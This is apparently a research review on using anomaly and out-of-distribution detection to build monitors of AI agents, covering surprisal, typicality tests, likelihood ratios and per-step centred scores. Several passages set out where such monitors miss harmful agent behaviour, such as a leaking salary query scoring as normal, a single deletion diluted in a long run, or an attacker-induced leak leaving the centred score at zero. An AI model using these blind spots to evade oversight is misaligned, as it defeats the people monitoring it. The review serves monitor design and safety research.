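Unlike densities, the probabilities of discrete outcomes do not change when the outcomes are relabelled. If a monitor gives a 10% probability to a call to an email tool, it gives the same 10% after someone renames the tool or stores its name as a code number. The change-of-variables argument therefore does not apply directly to the surprisal of text or tool names, but it does apply to monitors that compute densities from durations, embeddings or a model's internal activations.

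Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar choice remains in the discrete case, because someone has to decide which outcomes count as the same. Suppose the agent sends email 10% of the time, spread evenly over 50 recipients. A monitor that records only the tool gives each email 3.3 bits of surprisal, while one that also records the recipient gives it 9.0. If the threshold is 8 bits, the first monitor flags none of the emails and the second flags all of them, though both assign the correct probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh list other such choices, including how to split text into tokens and which language to write in.

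Models that assign probabilities to discrete pixel values also rate house numbers as too normal, so the difference between density and probability cannot fully explain this. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) tested a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. After training on CIFAR-10, the model averaged 3.12 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.13 on house numbers. Not every unfamiliar set scored lower than the new photographs, since faces averaged 3.33.

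They then trained a version that could see only preceding pixels up to three away. This local model could learn that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, but not what a horse looks like. The images it generated had no recognisable content. It still scored house numbers at 2.13 bits, the same as the full model, and CIFAR-10 at 3.25. Nearly all of the score therefore reflected local texture, which is common to most images and simpler in house numbers.

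Agents' logs also contain many local patterns, such as brackets, field names and file paths. Most tokens in a correctly formatted harmful tool call would be unsurprising, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding that only a few tokens stood out when an assistant called the wrong tool. But modern language models use far more context than Zhang and colleagues' local model, and they may predict a call's content as well as its format. Training a local model on agents' logs and comparing its scores with a full model's would show how much of the surprisal comes from format.

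### The wrong question

Even a monitor with the right representation and a perfect model of normal behaviour would have only half of what it needs. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of a record $x$ from a normal agent, $r(x)$ its probability from a misbehaving one, and $\pi$ the share of records that come from misbehaving agents. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the agent was misbehaving are

$$\frac{P(\text{misbehaving} \mid x)}{P(\text{normal} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{r(x)}{q(x)}$$

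A surprise-based monitor estimates $q$ but not $r$. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that a low probability under the normal distribution is different from a high probability of coming from another one. The ratio of the two densities also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's problem, because a change of scale divides both by the same amount.

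Li and colleagues give an example in which a worse model of normal data detects abnormal data better. Normal values come from a Gaussian distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and abnormal values come from one centred on 2 with the same spread. A perfect model of the normal data is centred on 0, so it scores −2 and 2 as equally strange, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model wrongly centred on −1 scores 2 as stranger than −2, which raises the AUROC to 0.92, almost the highest possible here.

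The wrong model scores higher only because its error happens to point away from the abnormal data. If the abnormal values were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.50, no better than guessing, while the perfect model's would still be 0.86. A builder who does not know where the abnormal cases lie has no reason to prefer the wrong model.

They found a similar effect in real data. They took the internal features that an image classifier computes for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted a normal distribution to each class, as a common form of Mahalanobis distance does. They then gradually replaced the measured covariances with a standard matrix that treats every direction alike. As they did so, the model fitted ordinary images steadily worse but detected unfamiliar ones steadily better. In another experiment, flows of different sizes were trained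 on faces, and those that fitted faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs. How well a monitor predicts normal behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect abnormal behaviour.

Li and colleagues mostly criticise detectors built on classifiers, such as Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis score, because these miss differences the classifier had no reason to learn. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

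Other detectors use the classifier's uncertainty about its label, which can be low even for a completely new kind of input. Li and colleagues found this in text as well. They set the threshold for a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another so that 95% of familiar examples passed. More than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets also passed. One of those datasets poses the same kind of problem as the training data, so the model's confidence on it may have been justified. This illustrates their point that measuring whether a model can handle data is different from measuring whether the data are new.

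Larger models improved detection, but slowly. Li and colleagues estimated the best that any detector could do with a given set of features by training a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with features from a very large vision model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect on a difficult set of unfamiliar images. Actual detectors did worse, largely because they also measured distance along irrelevant directions in feature space. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by over 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at finding other kinds, so choosing them would require knowing in advance which kind to expect.

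### When detection is possible at all

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable for a set of pairs of normal and abnormal distributions if a single procedure, given enough normal data and no abnormal data, can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error on every pair in the set. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that this is impossible if the set includes every possible pair. The main obstacle is overlap, meaning that some inputs can come from either distribution. They conclude that no single detection method should be expected to work everywhere.

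Even when normal and abnormal cases don't overlap, a monitor may be unable to learn to tell them apart. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that for continuous data, any finite sample of normal cases is consistent with infinitely many distributions of normal cases. An unseen point may be normal under one and abnormal under another. If a share $\alpha$ of cases is abnormal, then for any learning procedure there are pairs of distributions on which its expected error is at least about $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. If 2% of cases are abnormal, this bound is about 1.96%, only slightly below the 2% error of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

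Detection becomes possible if the builder knows, for example, that every abnormal case lies more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible normal case. The monitor can then draw a ball of radius $\tau$ around each normal example it has seen and flag everything outside the balls. It never misses an abnormal case, and its false alarms become rarer as the balls cover more of the normal region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works, although the number of examples needed may have no fixed limit unless the normal region is bounded. Non-overlapping normal and abnormal distributions are also learnable if one of them has a density that changes smoothly and no faster than a known rate.

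This procedure treats all unfamiliar behaviour as abnormal until its data include a similar example. It has perfect recall but also flags harmless new behaviour, and no scoring method can avoid these false alarms without losing recall or making further assumptions.

If an agent's log has a maximum length and consists of tokens or tool names, the number of possible logs is finite. Fang and colleagues prove that when normal and abnormal inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable for ordinary fully connected neural networks exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. In principle, a monitor could memorise every normal log and flag the rest. But an agent with 100 tools that takes 20 steps has $10^{40}$ possible sequences of tool names alone, so memorising the normal ones is impractical. A monitor has to generalise from the logs it has, so it needs an assumption about which unseen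 logs resemble normal ones.

The requirement that the gap be known is also hard to meet for misbehaviour. When a harmful action looks identical in the log to a harmless one, the gap is zero. Where more context would separate the two, the builder would still have to know how large the gap is.

### Tables of numbers

Some agent monitors, like Dubey's, use a few dozen numbers per step instead of raw text or images. These numbers are more like spreadsheet rows than photographs, and the evidence for data of this kind is more encouraging.

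Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained a simple flow on the normal rows of each of 47 tables from ADBench, a standard benchmark, and flagged new rows with low likelihood (*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*). The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of 14 methods. It scored below 0.5 on only one table, a set of yeast data (0.465). Eight of the 13 other methods also scored below 0.5 on that table, so the data were probably difficult for detectors in general. On four more tables, the flow scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

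Kim and colleagues report that the paradox did not occur on any table, but their definition is demanding. Most other methods must beat the flow, and all of those must do so by a clear margin, so a single method that is barely better rules the paradox out. The count of AUROCs below 0.5, one in 47 tables, is more informative here and also supports their conclusion. They chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on the same tables, which makes the comparison between methods fair but the absolute figures somewhat optimistic.

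They attribute the difference between tables and images to size and correlation. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, and the columns are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels. To test the effect of size, they compressed images into fewer and fewer independent components. When CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10, was the normal data and house numbers were the abnormal data, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. When the two datasets were swapped, it fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Using fewer components weakened the inversion but did not remove it, and it made the detector less reliable in the case where it had worked.

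The paradox also disappeared when Kim and colleagues used embeddings of images and text from pretrained networks, but detection on some text datasets was still poor. The flow's AUROC was 0.65 on newsgroup posts, 0.62 on Amazon reviews and 0.50, no better than chance, on film reviews. Monitors that summarise an agent's messages as embeddings may therefore avoid rating abnormal text as especially normal but still fail to distinguish it from normal text.

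It is uncertain how far the results for tables apply to agents. Each step has about as many numbers as a table has columns, but a monitor that adds up surprisal over a run of 40 steps with 50 numbers each is scoring 2,000 numbers, and consecutive steps are often closely related. This makes a run more like an image in size and structure. If a misbehaving agent is slightly more regular than a normal one at every step, the difference in total surprisal grows in proportion to the number of steps. Random variation in the total grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of that number if the steps are independent. Over a long run, the misbehaving agent could therefore look reliably more normal than the normal one.

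## Do typicality tests do better than a likelihood threshold?

An image model can assign lower surprisal to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. A typicality test is meant to catch such cases by raising an alarm whenever surprisal is far above or below its usual level. It relies on the fact that a sample with many independent parts almost always has close to the average surprisal.

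### Why the likeliest outcome almost never occurs

Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails. Yet 100 heads would come up only about once in three trillion sets of 100 tosses. There are so many sequences with roughly 75 heads that together they have nearly all the probability.

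A normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each, behaves in the same way. The surprisal of a point $x$ is

$$-\log p(x) = 500\log 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$$

so the density is highest at the centre. For a random sample, $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of 1,000 squared values that average 1. Half of that sum is about 500, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500}$, or 22.4. The log density at the centre is therefore 500 nats (the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms) above the average sample's, a gap of about 22 standard deviations. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell between 29 and 34 units from the centre, and practically none fall near the centre itself.

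The general result is the asymptotic equipartition property. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are independent draws from $p$, then for any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$,

$$P\left(\left|-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i) - H(p)\right| \le \epsilon\right) \to 1 \quad\text{as } n \to \infty$$

The average surprisal of a long sample is almost certain to be close to the entropy. The samples that meet this condition form the typical set. For a coin biased towards heads, the all-heads sequence is not in this set, even though it is the most probable sequence.

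An image's pixels are not independent draws, so the result doesn't apply directly to a single image. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, note that the proofs they know of cover only certain families of distributions, which don't describe most practical data.

### A test for batches

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, avoid this difficulty by testing a batch of $M$ cases at once. Their test has four steps:

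1. Compute the average surprisal of the training data, $\hat{H}$.
2. Draw many batches of $M$ cases at random, with replacement, from normal cases kept out of training. For each batch, record the gap between its average surprisal and $\hat{H}$. This resampling is called the bootstrap.
3. Set the tolerance $\epsilon$ at the 99th percentile of these gaps.
4. Flag a new batch $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_M$ if its own gap is larger in either direction:

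$$\left|-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(\tilde{x}_m) - \hat{H}\right| > \epsilon$$

They tried it on image pairs that had defeated a one-sided threshold, using the flow Glow and PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. These are some of the shares of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged:

| Model and training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
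|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, clothing | Digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test flagged at most 5% of normal batches. An ordinary t-test on the difference in average surprisal did about as well in most of these cases, so most of the benefit comes from checking for unusually low as well as unusually high surprisal, rather than from the bootstrap.

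PixelCNN gave letters almost exactly the same range of surprisals as clothing, so the test could not tell them apart at any batch size. The test could tell them apart with Glow, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the images. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches from the related set CIFAR-100, even with 150 images in each batch. With a model trained on faces, the average surprisal of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of new faces was, so any tolerance that flagged the CIFAR images would also flag the new faces.

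### One action or many?

Batches help because averaging reduces random variation. If normal scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and abnormal scores differ from them by $\delta$ on average, the average score of $M$ abnormal cases is $\delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma$ standard errors from the normal average. When $\delta$ equals $\sigma$ and the scores are normally distributed, a test with 1% false alarms catches about 6% of single abnormal cases, 12% of batches of two, 72% of batches of ten and 99% of batches of 25. Glow's results on letters are close to this pattern.

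An agent monitor often has to judge a single action, such as a command that is about to run. It could score the action together with the steps before it, but the calculation holds only if every case in the batch is abnormal. If only one of the $M$ cases is abnormal, that case shifts the average by $\delta/M$, and the gap shrinks to $\delta/(\sigma\sqrt{M})$ standard errors. In the earlier file task, deleting customer records scores about 6.3 standard deviations above the average step, but it raises the average by only 1.4 standard errors in a 20-step run and 0.6 in a 100-step run.

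Advani ran into this dilution while designing Trajectory Guard. An early version averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a plan and flagged unusual averages. Its F1 score stayed below 0.70 because a plan with one wrong step had nearly the same average as a valid plan.

Batches are better suited to detecting habits. An agent in the file task that only reads files, including ones it should not read, scores 0.04 bits at each step, so a one-sided threshold would never flag it. A two-sided test could eventually detect the absence of writes and deletions. But a normal agent has a 1% chance of reading about 150 files in a row, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would need roughly that many steps.

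A single record can be enough for a typicality test if it contains many independent measurements, because each counts as a draw. The misbehaving agent described earlier follows a fixed script, so ten measurements of its work vary half as much as a normal agent's. A one-sided score gave an AUROC of 0.02, but scoring each record by its distance from the average surprisal, in either direction, raises it to about 0.91.

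Wang and colleagues measured how well this works on single images. Their two-sided score is the distance from the median likelihood of normal images. They also devised a white-noise test, which uses a model to predict each pixel from the ones before it and then examines the errors. On familiar images the errors should show no pattern, while on unfamiliar ones they tend to keep traces of shapes the model did not expect, so errors at nearby pixels are correlated. These are the AUROCs with models that predict pixels in order:

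| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Low likelihood only | Two-sided | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two-sided score has an average AUROC of 0.76 and the one-sided score 0.39, so typicality helps with single images. But on faces, where high surprisal was a good warning sign, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.77 because the two-sided score also flags ordinary photographs with unusually low surprisal. For an agent monitor, the equivalent would be false alarms over very routine work.

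None of these scores is sensitive to meaning. When Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the normal set and only CIFAR-100 classes with different subjects as the abnormal set, the three scores had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.58 with the same type of model. The white-noise test reached 0.84 when they applied it to an autoencoder's errors instead.

### Why does the test work?

Researchers disagree about why house numbers have low surprisal. One view, the typical set hypothesis, is that they lie in a thin region of high density under the true distribution of the training images, not only under the model's. Wang and colleagues, who build on this view, found that even a multivariate normal distribution fitted to CIFAR-10 gives house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.02, so the inversion does not require a deep network. This is limited evidence for the hypothesis,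 because a normal distribution models photographs poorly, and the poor fit could also explain the inversion.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute detection failures to the model. They assume that no image of a house number could come from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, in which case a plain likelihood threshold on a perfect model would detect every such image.

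Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary definition of normal. In the coin example, one could replace a sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails in the set with the sequence of all heads. The new set is the same size and has a slightly higher total probability, but it now counts all heads as normal and excludes an unremarkable sequence. They see no reason why the nearly equal probabilities of the typical set's members should matter for detecting anomalies.

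A model can fit normal records almost perfectly and still be wrong about abnormal ones. In a case adapted from one of their examples, there are a million equally likely normal records and 100 abnormal ones that never occur in normal work. The monitor mistakenly assigns 0.01% of the total probability to the abnormal records, split equally, and spreads the rest equally over the normal ones. Each abnormal record then has a slightly higher probability than each normal one. The average surprisal of normal records rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156 nats, which a builder would be unlikely to notice when testing on new normal records.

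In this example a typicality test would also be nearly useless, because normal and abnormal records have almost the same surprisal. If the monitor instead misplaces 1% of the probability, each abnormal record scores 9.2 nats and each normal one 13.8. A one-sided threshold then does worse than before, but a two-sided test flags every abnormal record. This fits Zhang and colleagues' interpretation of the published results, that typicality tests may work by compensating for the model's errors.

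The evidence is mixed on whether estimation error explains the inversion. Kamkari and colleagues found the inversion even with a flow's own generated images, so estimation error is not the only cause. Wang and colleagues produced another case by treating a trained image generator as the true distribution. They made abnormal images by setting half of the generator's internal code to zero, and these images had a higher density under the generator than normal ones did. But neither result establishes the true distribution of CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about it is untestable.

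The dispute affects what a builder should try to fix. If the model is at fault, the builder should lower the probability it gives to records that normal work could never produce. Zhang and colleagues did this for images by training a model to give particular unfamiliar images low density, with little loss on normal ones, but their method requires examples of the unfamiliar images. If a normal agent could also produce the harmful record, no improvement to the model will perfectly separate harmful records from normal ones. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, avoid the question by combining likelihood and typicality in a single score.

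### What every test misses

Zhang and colleagues prove that no test based on a single score can detect every kind of anomaly, even with a perfect model of normal data. For any such score, some abnormal distributions produce each score exactly as often as normal data does. With surprisal, moving probability among equally likely outcomes can create such a distribution. The agent in the earlier search task that always sends the salary query is an example, and a typicality test would miss it however large the batch.

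Wang and colleagues describe a sequence of values that repeats every two positions and whose average square exactly matches the value a typicality test checks for. The typicality test therefore doesn't flag the sequence, but a white-noise test detects the repetition. A typicality test would also miss an agent that alternates between two actions whose surprisals average out to the usual level. Both groups conclude that a useful test needs some assumption about what the anomalies look like.

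### Centring the score at each step

Monitors that predict an agent's next action can do something that is harder with images. At each step the monitor has a probability for every possible action, so it can compute the surprisal it expects, $H(p)$, and compare it with what happened. The centred log-probability of an action $a$ is

$$D(a) = \log p(a) + H(p)$$

If the agent samples its action from $p$, then $\log p(a)$ averages $-H(p)$ and $D$ averages zero, however varied the task is. If the agent's actions follow $q$ instead, the average is

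$$\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) + H(p) \;=\; H(p) - H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$$

The monitor's error has returned in the last term, and it now also affects $H(p)$. Here is what centring does to the actions in the earlier example, assuming that the monitor gives the remaining probability in the calendar task to writing a file:

| Action | Surprisal (bits) | Expected surprisal | Centred score | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
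| Read a file | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 | No |
| Delete customer records | 6.64 | 0.22 | −6.42 | Yes |
| Ordinary search query | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 | No |
| Salary query, to leak | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 | Yes |
| Call the new calendar tool | 9.97 | 1.01 | −8.96 | No |

Centring surprisal on its expected value stops varied work from looking suspicious just because it is varied. A file run with 19 reads and one deletion now averages −0.15 bits per step, while a harmless search run averages 0. The harmful file run is further from zero, so it ranks as slightly more unusual. But the harmless calendar call is still further from zero than the deletion, because the monitor calculates its expected surprisal of 1.01 bits from the same outdated probabilities as the surprisal itself.

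Experiments on detecting AI-written text support the first point. These detectors treat predictable text as a sign of a machine. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) found that plain surprisal scored formal human essays as more machine-like than informal human writing, with an AUROC of 0.675. Fast-DetectGPT, which compares the log-probability of a text with what the model expects at each position, gave an AUROC of 0.328, meaning it tended to score the informal writing as more machine-like.

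A centred score of zero is a sign that the actions could have come from $p$, not that they are good. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, explain the problem for a model stuck in a loop. As it repeats itself confidently, the probability of each next token approaches one, so the log-probability, the entropy and the centred score all approach zero. They therefore built a monitor that gives more than half its weight to repeated phrases and to rising confidence in them, and only a tenth to log-probability.

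When that monitor raised an alarm, the system regenerated the text from an earlier point. In one run on 500 mathematics problems, the model answered 281 correctly with the full monitor, 280 with a version that checked only for repetition, and 276 with no monitor. The differences are small and provide no evidence that the other signals added much to a direct check for repetition.

The same limit applies to deliberate misconduct. Suppose the monitor uses the probabilities of the agent's own model, and an attacker's instructions cause that model to leak a file. The model still samples each token from its own distribution given those instructions, so the centred score still averages zero.

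### Long texts

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version of the equipartition property for language models without assuming that tokens are independent. As a model writes a longer text, the logarithm of the text's perplexity approaches the average entropy of the model's predictions for each token. The proof requires only that every token the model can choose has at least some minimum probability.

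They checked this with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model's own texts stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted value. A magazine article and a text by ChatGPT were several standard deviations more surprising to Llama than its entropy predicted. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were less surprising than predicted, because Llama had memorised them.

These are only a few texts, but they show that the method can detect whether a particular model wrote a text. A monitor could use this to detect that someone has replaced the agent's model, but it would also flag a harmless upgrade, much as Dubey's monitor flagged healthy runs after a change of model.

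Estimating the normal surprisal of a whole run from runs generated by the monitor's own model can give the wrong value. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the entropy of text that models generate with the models' surprisal on human text. The two are equal for a perfect model. In general, the entropy minus the surprisal is $H(p) - H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, applied to whole texts. In models without instruction tuning, entropy rose steadily as the generated text grew longer, while surprisal on human text stayed level or fell slightly. A monitor calibrated on such a model's output would rate normal human text as too predictable. Instruction tuning lowers entropy, and in the largest tuned models it is too low, so a monitor calibrated on their output would rate normal text as too surprising.

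Larger models hardly reduce the gap for prose. At the rate that Cao and colleagues consider typical, reducing it by 90% would take about ten billion times as much training data. The gap shrinks faster for code, where the same reduction would take roughly 2,000 times as much. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a worst-case limit on the gap, but this limit grows with the length of the text, so it guarantees little over a long run even for a very accurate model.

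In the image experiments, detection of letters in batches of 25 fell from 100% to zero when Nalisnick and colleagues estimated normal surprisal from Glow's own samples instead of its training images. Real records of normal behaviour are a better reference than a model's samples. Centring at each step also avoids the drift, because the monitor conditions each prediction on what the agent actually did, but it still depends on the accuracy of each prediction.

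### Typicality without entropy

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *K4*, use the word "typicality" for a different method, which they test on logs from servers and supercomputers. K4 turns each window of up to 320 log lines into an embedding and compares it with embeddings of normal windows. It records four facts about the neighbourhood:

- whether the new window lies close to any normal one, where "close" depends on how tightly the normal windows cluster there;
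- how many normal windows have it in their neighbourhood;
- what share of the normal windows lie in its own neighbourhood;
- whether its nearest normal window does.

A small detector then learns which combinations of these four numbers are usual for normal windows. K4 doesn't use a probability model of the log, so it avoids the problem of high density in a thin region. It reached AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on three public datasets. DeepLog, an older detector that predicts the next log entry and flags unexpected ones, scored between 0.500 and 0.896 in the same tests.

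These figures are probably optimistic. Chen and colleagues chose the settings with the highest AUROC on each dataset. Their windows also started every five lines, so neighbouring windows shared 315 of their 320 lines. If some normal test windows overlapped training windows, the overlap alone would have made them look familiar. Two of the four numbers depend on distances between test windows, so a window's score can change with the other windows in the batch. A monitor that must judge one action immediately would have to compute those two numbers differently.

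In one experiment, they varied the number of normal training windows and measured how many normal test windows the detector flagged when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal ones:

| Normal training windows | False alarms at 95% recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 71.5% | 0.651 |
| 5,000 | 18.7% | 0.941 |
| 20,000 | 2.8% | 0.980 |

The logs and the faults came from the same source throughout, so most of the false alarms with 500 windows came from gaps in the detector's knowledge of normal operation. More data removed nearly all of them. The faults it still missed were mostly in windows with very few abnormal lines, where the normal lines masked the abnormal ones. Chen and colleagues warn that such sparse anomalies are often the most dangerous, because they can be early signs of a fault or a stealthy break-in.

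## Can the score be corrected for what is hard to predict?

Subtracting each action's expected surprisal from its actual surprisal stopped varied searches from looking suspicious, but the harmless calendar call still scored higher than the deletion of customer records. Researchers have also tried removing the general difficulty of the material from the score, compensating for instructions missing from the monitor's input, and measuring the monitor's lack of knowledge about a situation.

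### Subtracting a background model

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that were absent from a classifier's training data. They trained a network on DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 to predict each letter from the letters before it. The network's likelihoods barely distinguished these classes from ones discovered after 2016 (AUROC 0.626). The likelihood depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria and can be the same in a known class and a new one.

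Their remedy is a second model, trained on the same fragments after a program has replaced 10% to 20% of the letters at random. This destroys the distinctive patterns but preserves the general composition. If $p$ is the main model and $p_0$ this background model, the corrected score is

$$S(x) = \log p_0(x) - \log p(x)$$

which is the surprisal under the main model minus the surprisal under the background model. Over normal behaviour $q$, the entropy appears in both terms and cancels, so the average score is

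$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) - \mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0)$$

The corrected score still contains the monitor's own error, minus the background model's error. In Bayes' rule, the background model stands in for the unknown distribution of abnormal cases, so the correction works to the extent that the model approximates that distribution well.

For image models, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits against clothing, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. For DNA the AUROC rose only to 0.755, and DNA, as a sequence of discrete letters, is more like an agent's log than images are. Ren and colleagues chose settings such as the replacement rate using unfamiliar examples of a different kind from the test examples. They report that simulated examples can serve the same purpose.

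Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use a file compressor instead of a second trained model. If $L(x)$ is the compressed size of an image in bits, their score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

The corrected score is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that needs $L(x)$ bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$. In the paper's experiments, compressed size alone accounted for most of the variation in the likelihoods. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950.

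The correction helped much less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++, a version of PixelCNN. Part of the apparent success with Glow may come from the difference between images the model had trained on and images it had not, because Serrà and colleagues compared the CIFAR-100 photographs with the model's training images. New CIFAR-10 photographs, compared in the same way, had an AUROC of 0.618.

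Both corrections can also damage a score that works. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* compares them on ten pairs of image sets, using one type of flow. These are the AUROCs for five of the pairs:

| Normal images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Minus compressed size | Likelihood ratio | Added noise | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
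| Faces | House numbers | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Digits | Clothing | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a model of digits correctly gave pictures of clothing higher surprise scores than digits. But the clothing pictures are also more complex, so subtracting each picture's compressed size from its score left clothing with lower scores than digits. A builder who does not know whether abnormal cases will be simpler or more complex than normal ones cannot tell whether this correction will help.

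The "added noise" column is the paper's own method. It adds random noise to each image before computing the likelihood, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \alpha(1-\lambda)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the image's similarity to the closest training image, according to a separate network trained on labelled photographs. Unfamiliar images get more noise, which raises their entropy, so they no longer look normal merely because they are simple.

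The results are excellent, but the likelihood contributes little to them. Similarity alone did as well, and so did a version that discarded the image and gave the flow pure noise of the same strength. Another test replaced the similarities with random values that separated the two sets only moderately (AUROC about 0.76). The method then scored 0.78 to 0.82, which the paper presents as a gain over similarity alone. However, the plain likelihood had scored at least 0.995 on the same pairs, so the badly chosen noise had lowered the score.

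An agent monitor could apply this method to embeddings of actions, but doing so would probably make the earlier problem worse. The calendar call would get the most noise because it is unlike anything in the old logs, while deleting customer records would get little because it resembles deleting temporary files.

*TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies a simpler correction to agents by averaging surprisal only over tokens that carry content. It leaves out common function words, highly predictable tokens and pure numbers so that routine text does not dilute the score. But without numbers, an invented sales figure or a wrong account number has no effect on the surprisal. The filtered score also includes the monitor's own error. Because surprisal can stay low while an agent loops or misuses its tools, *TRACER* takes the largest of four signals at each step, including one for repetition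 and one for a mismatch between an action and its result. When predicting failed tasks, the combined score improved on the AUROC of existing measures by up to 37.1%.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Any particular deal in bridge has a probability of about one in $5 \times 10^{28}$, yet nobody is astonished by an ordinary deal, because every other deal is just as improbable. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, turn this into a score. For an outcome with probability $p_i$, it adds up how much more probable each likelier outcome was:

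$$\xi(p_i) = \sum_j \max(0,\; p_j - p_i)$$

If three outcomes have probabilities 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, their scores are 0, 0.45 and 0.85. The most probable outcome always scores 0, and so does every outcome of a uniform distribution. A word with a probability of 1% scores 0.98 if the only alternative had 99%, but 0 if it was one of a hundred equally likely words. The name of a small village given as someone's birthplace is close to the second case.

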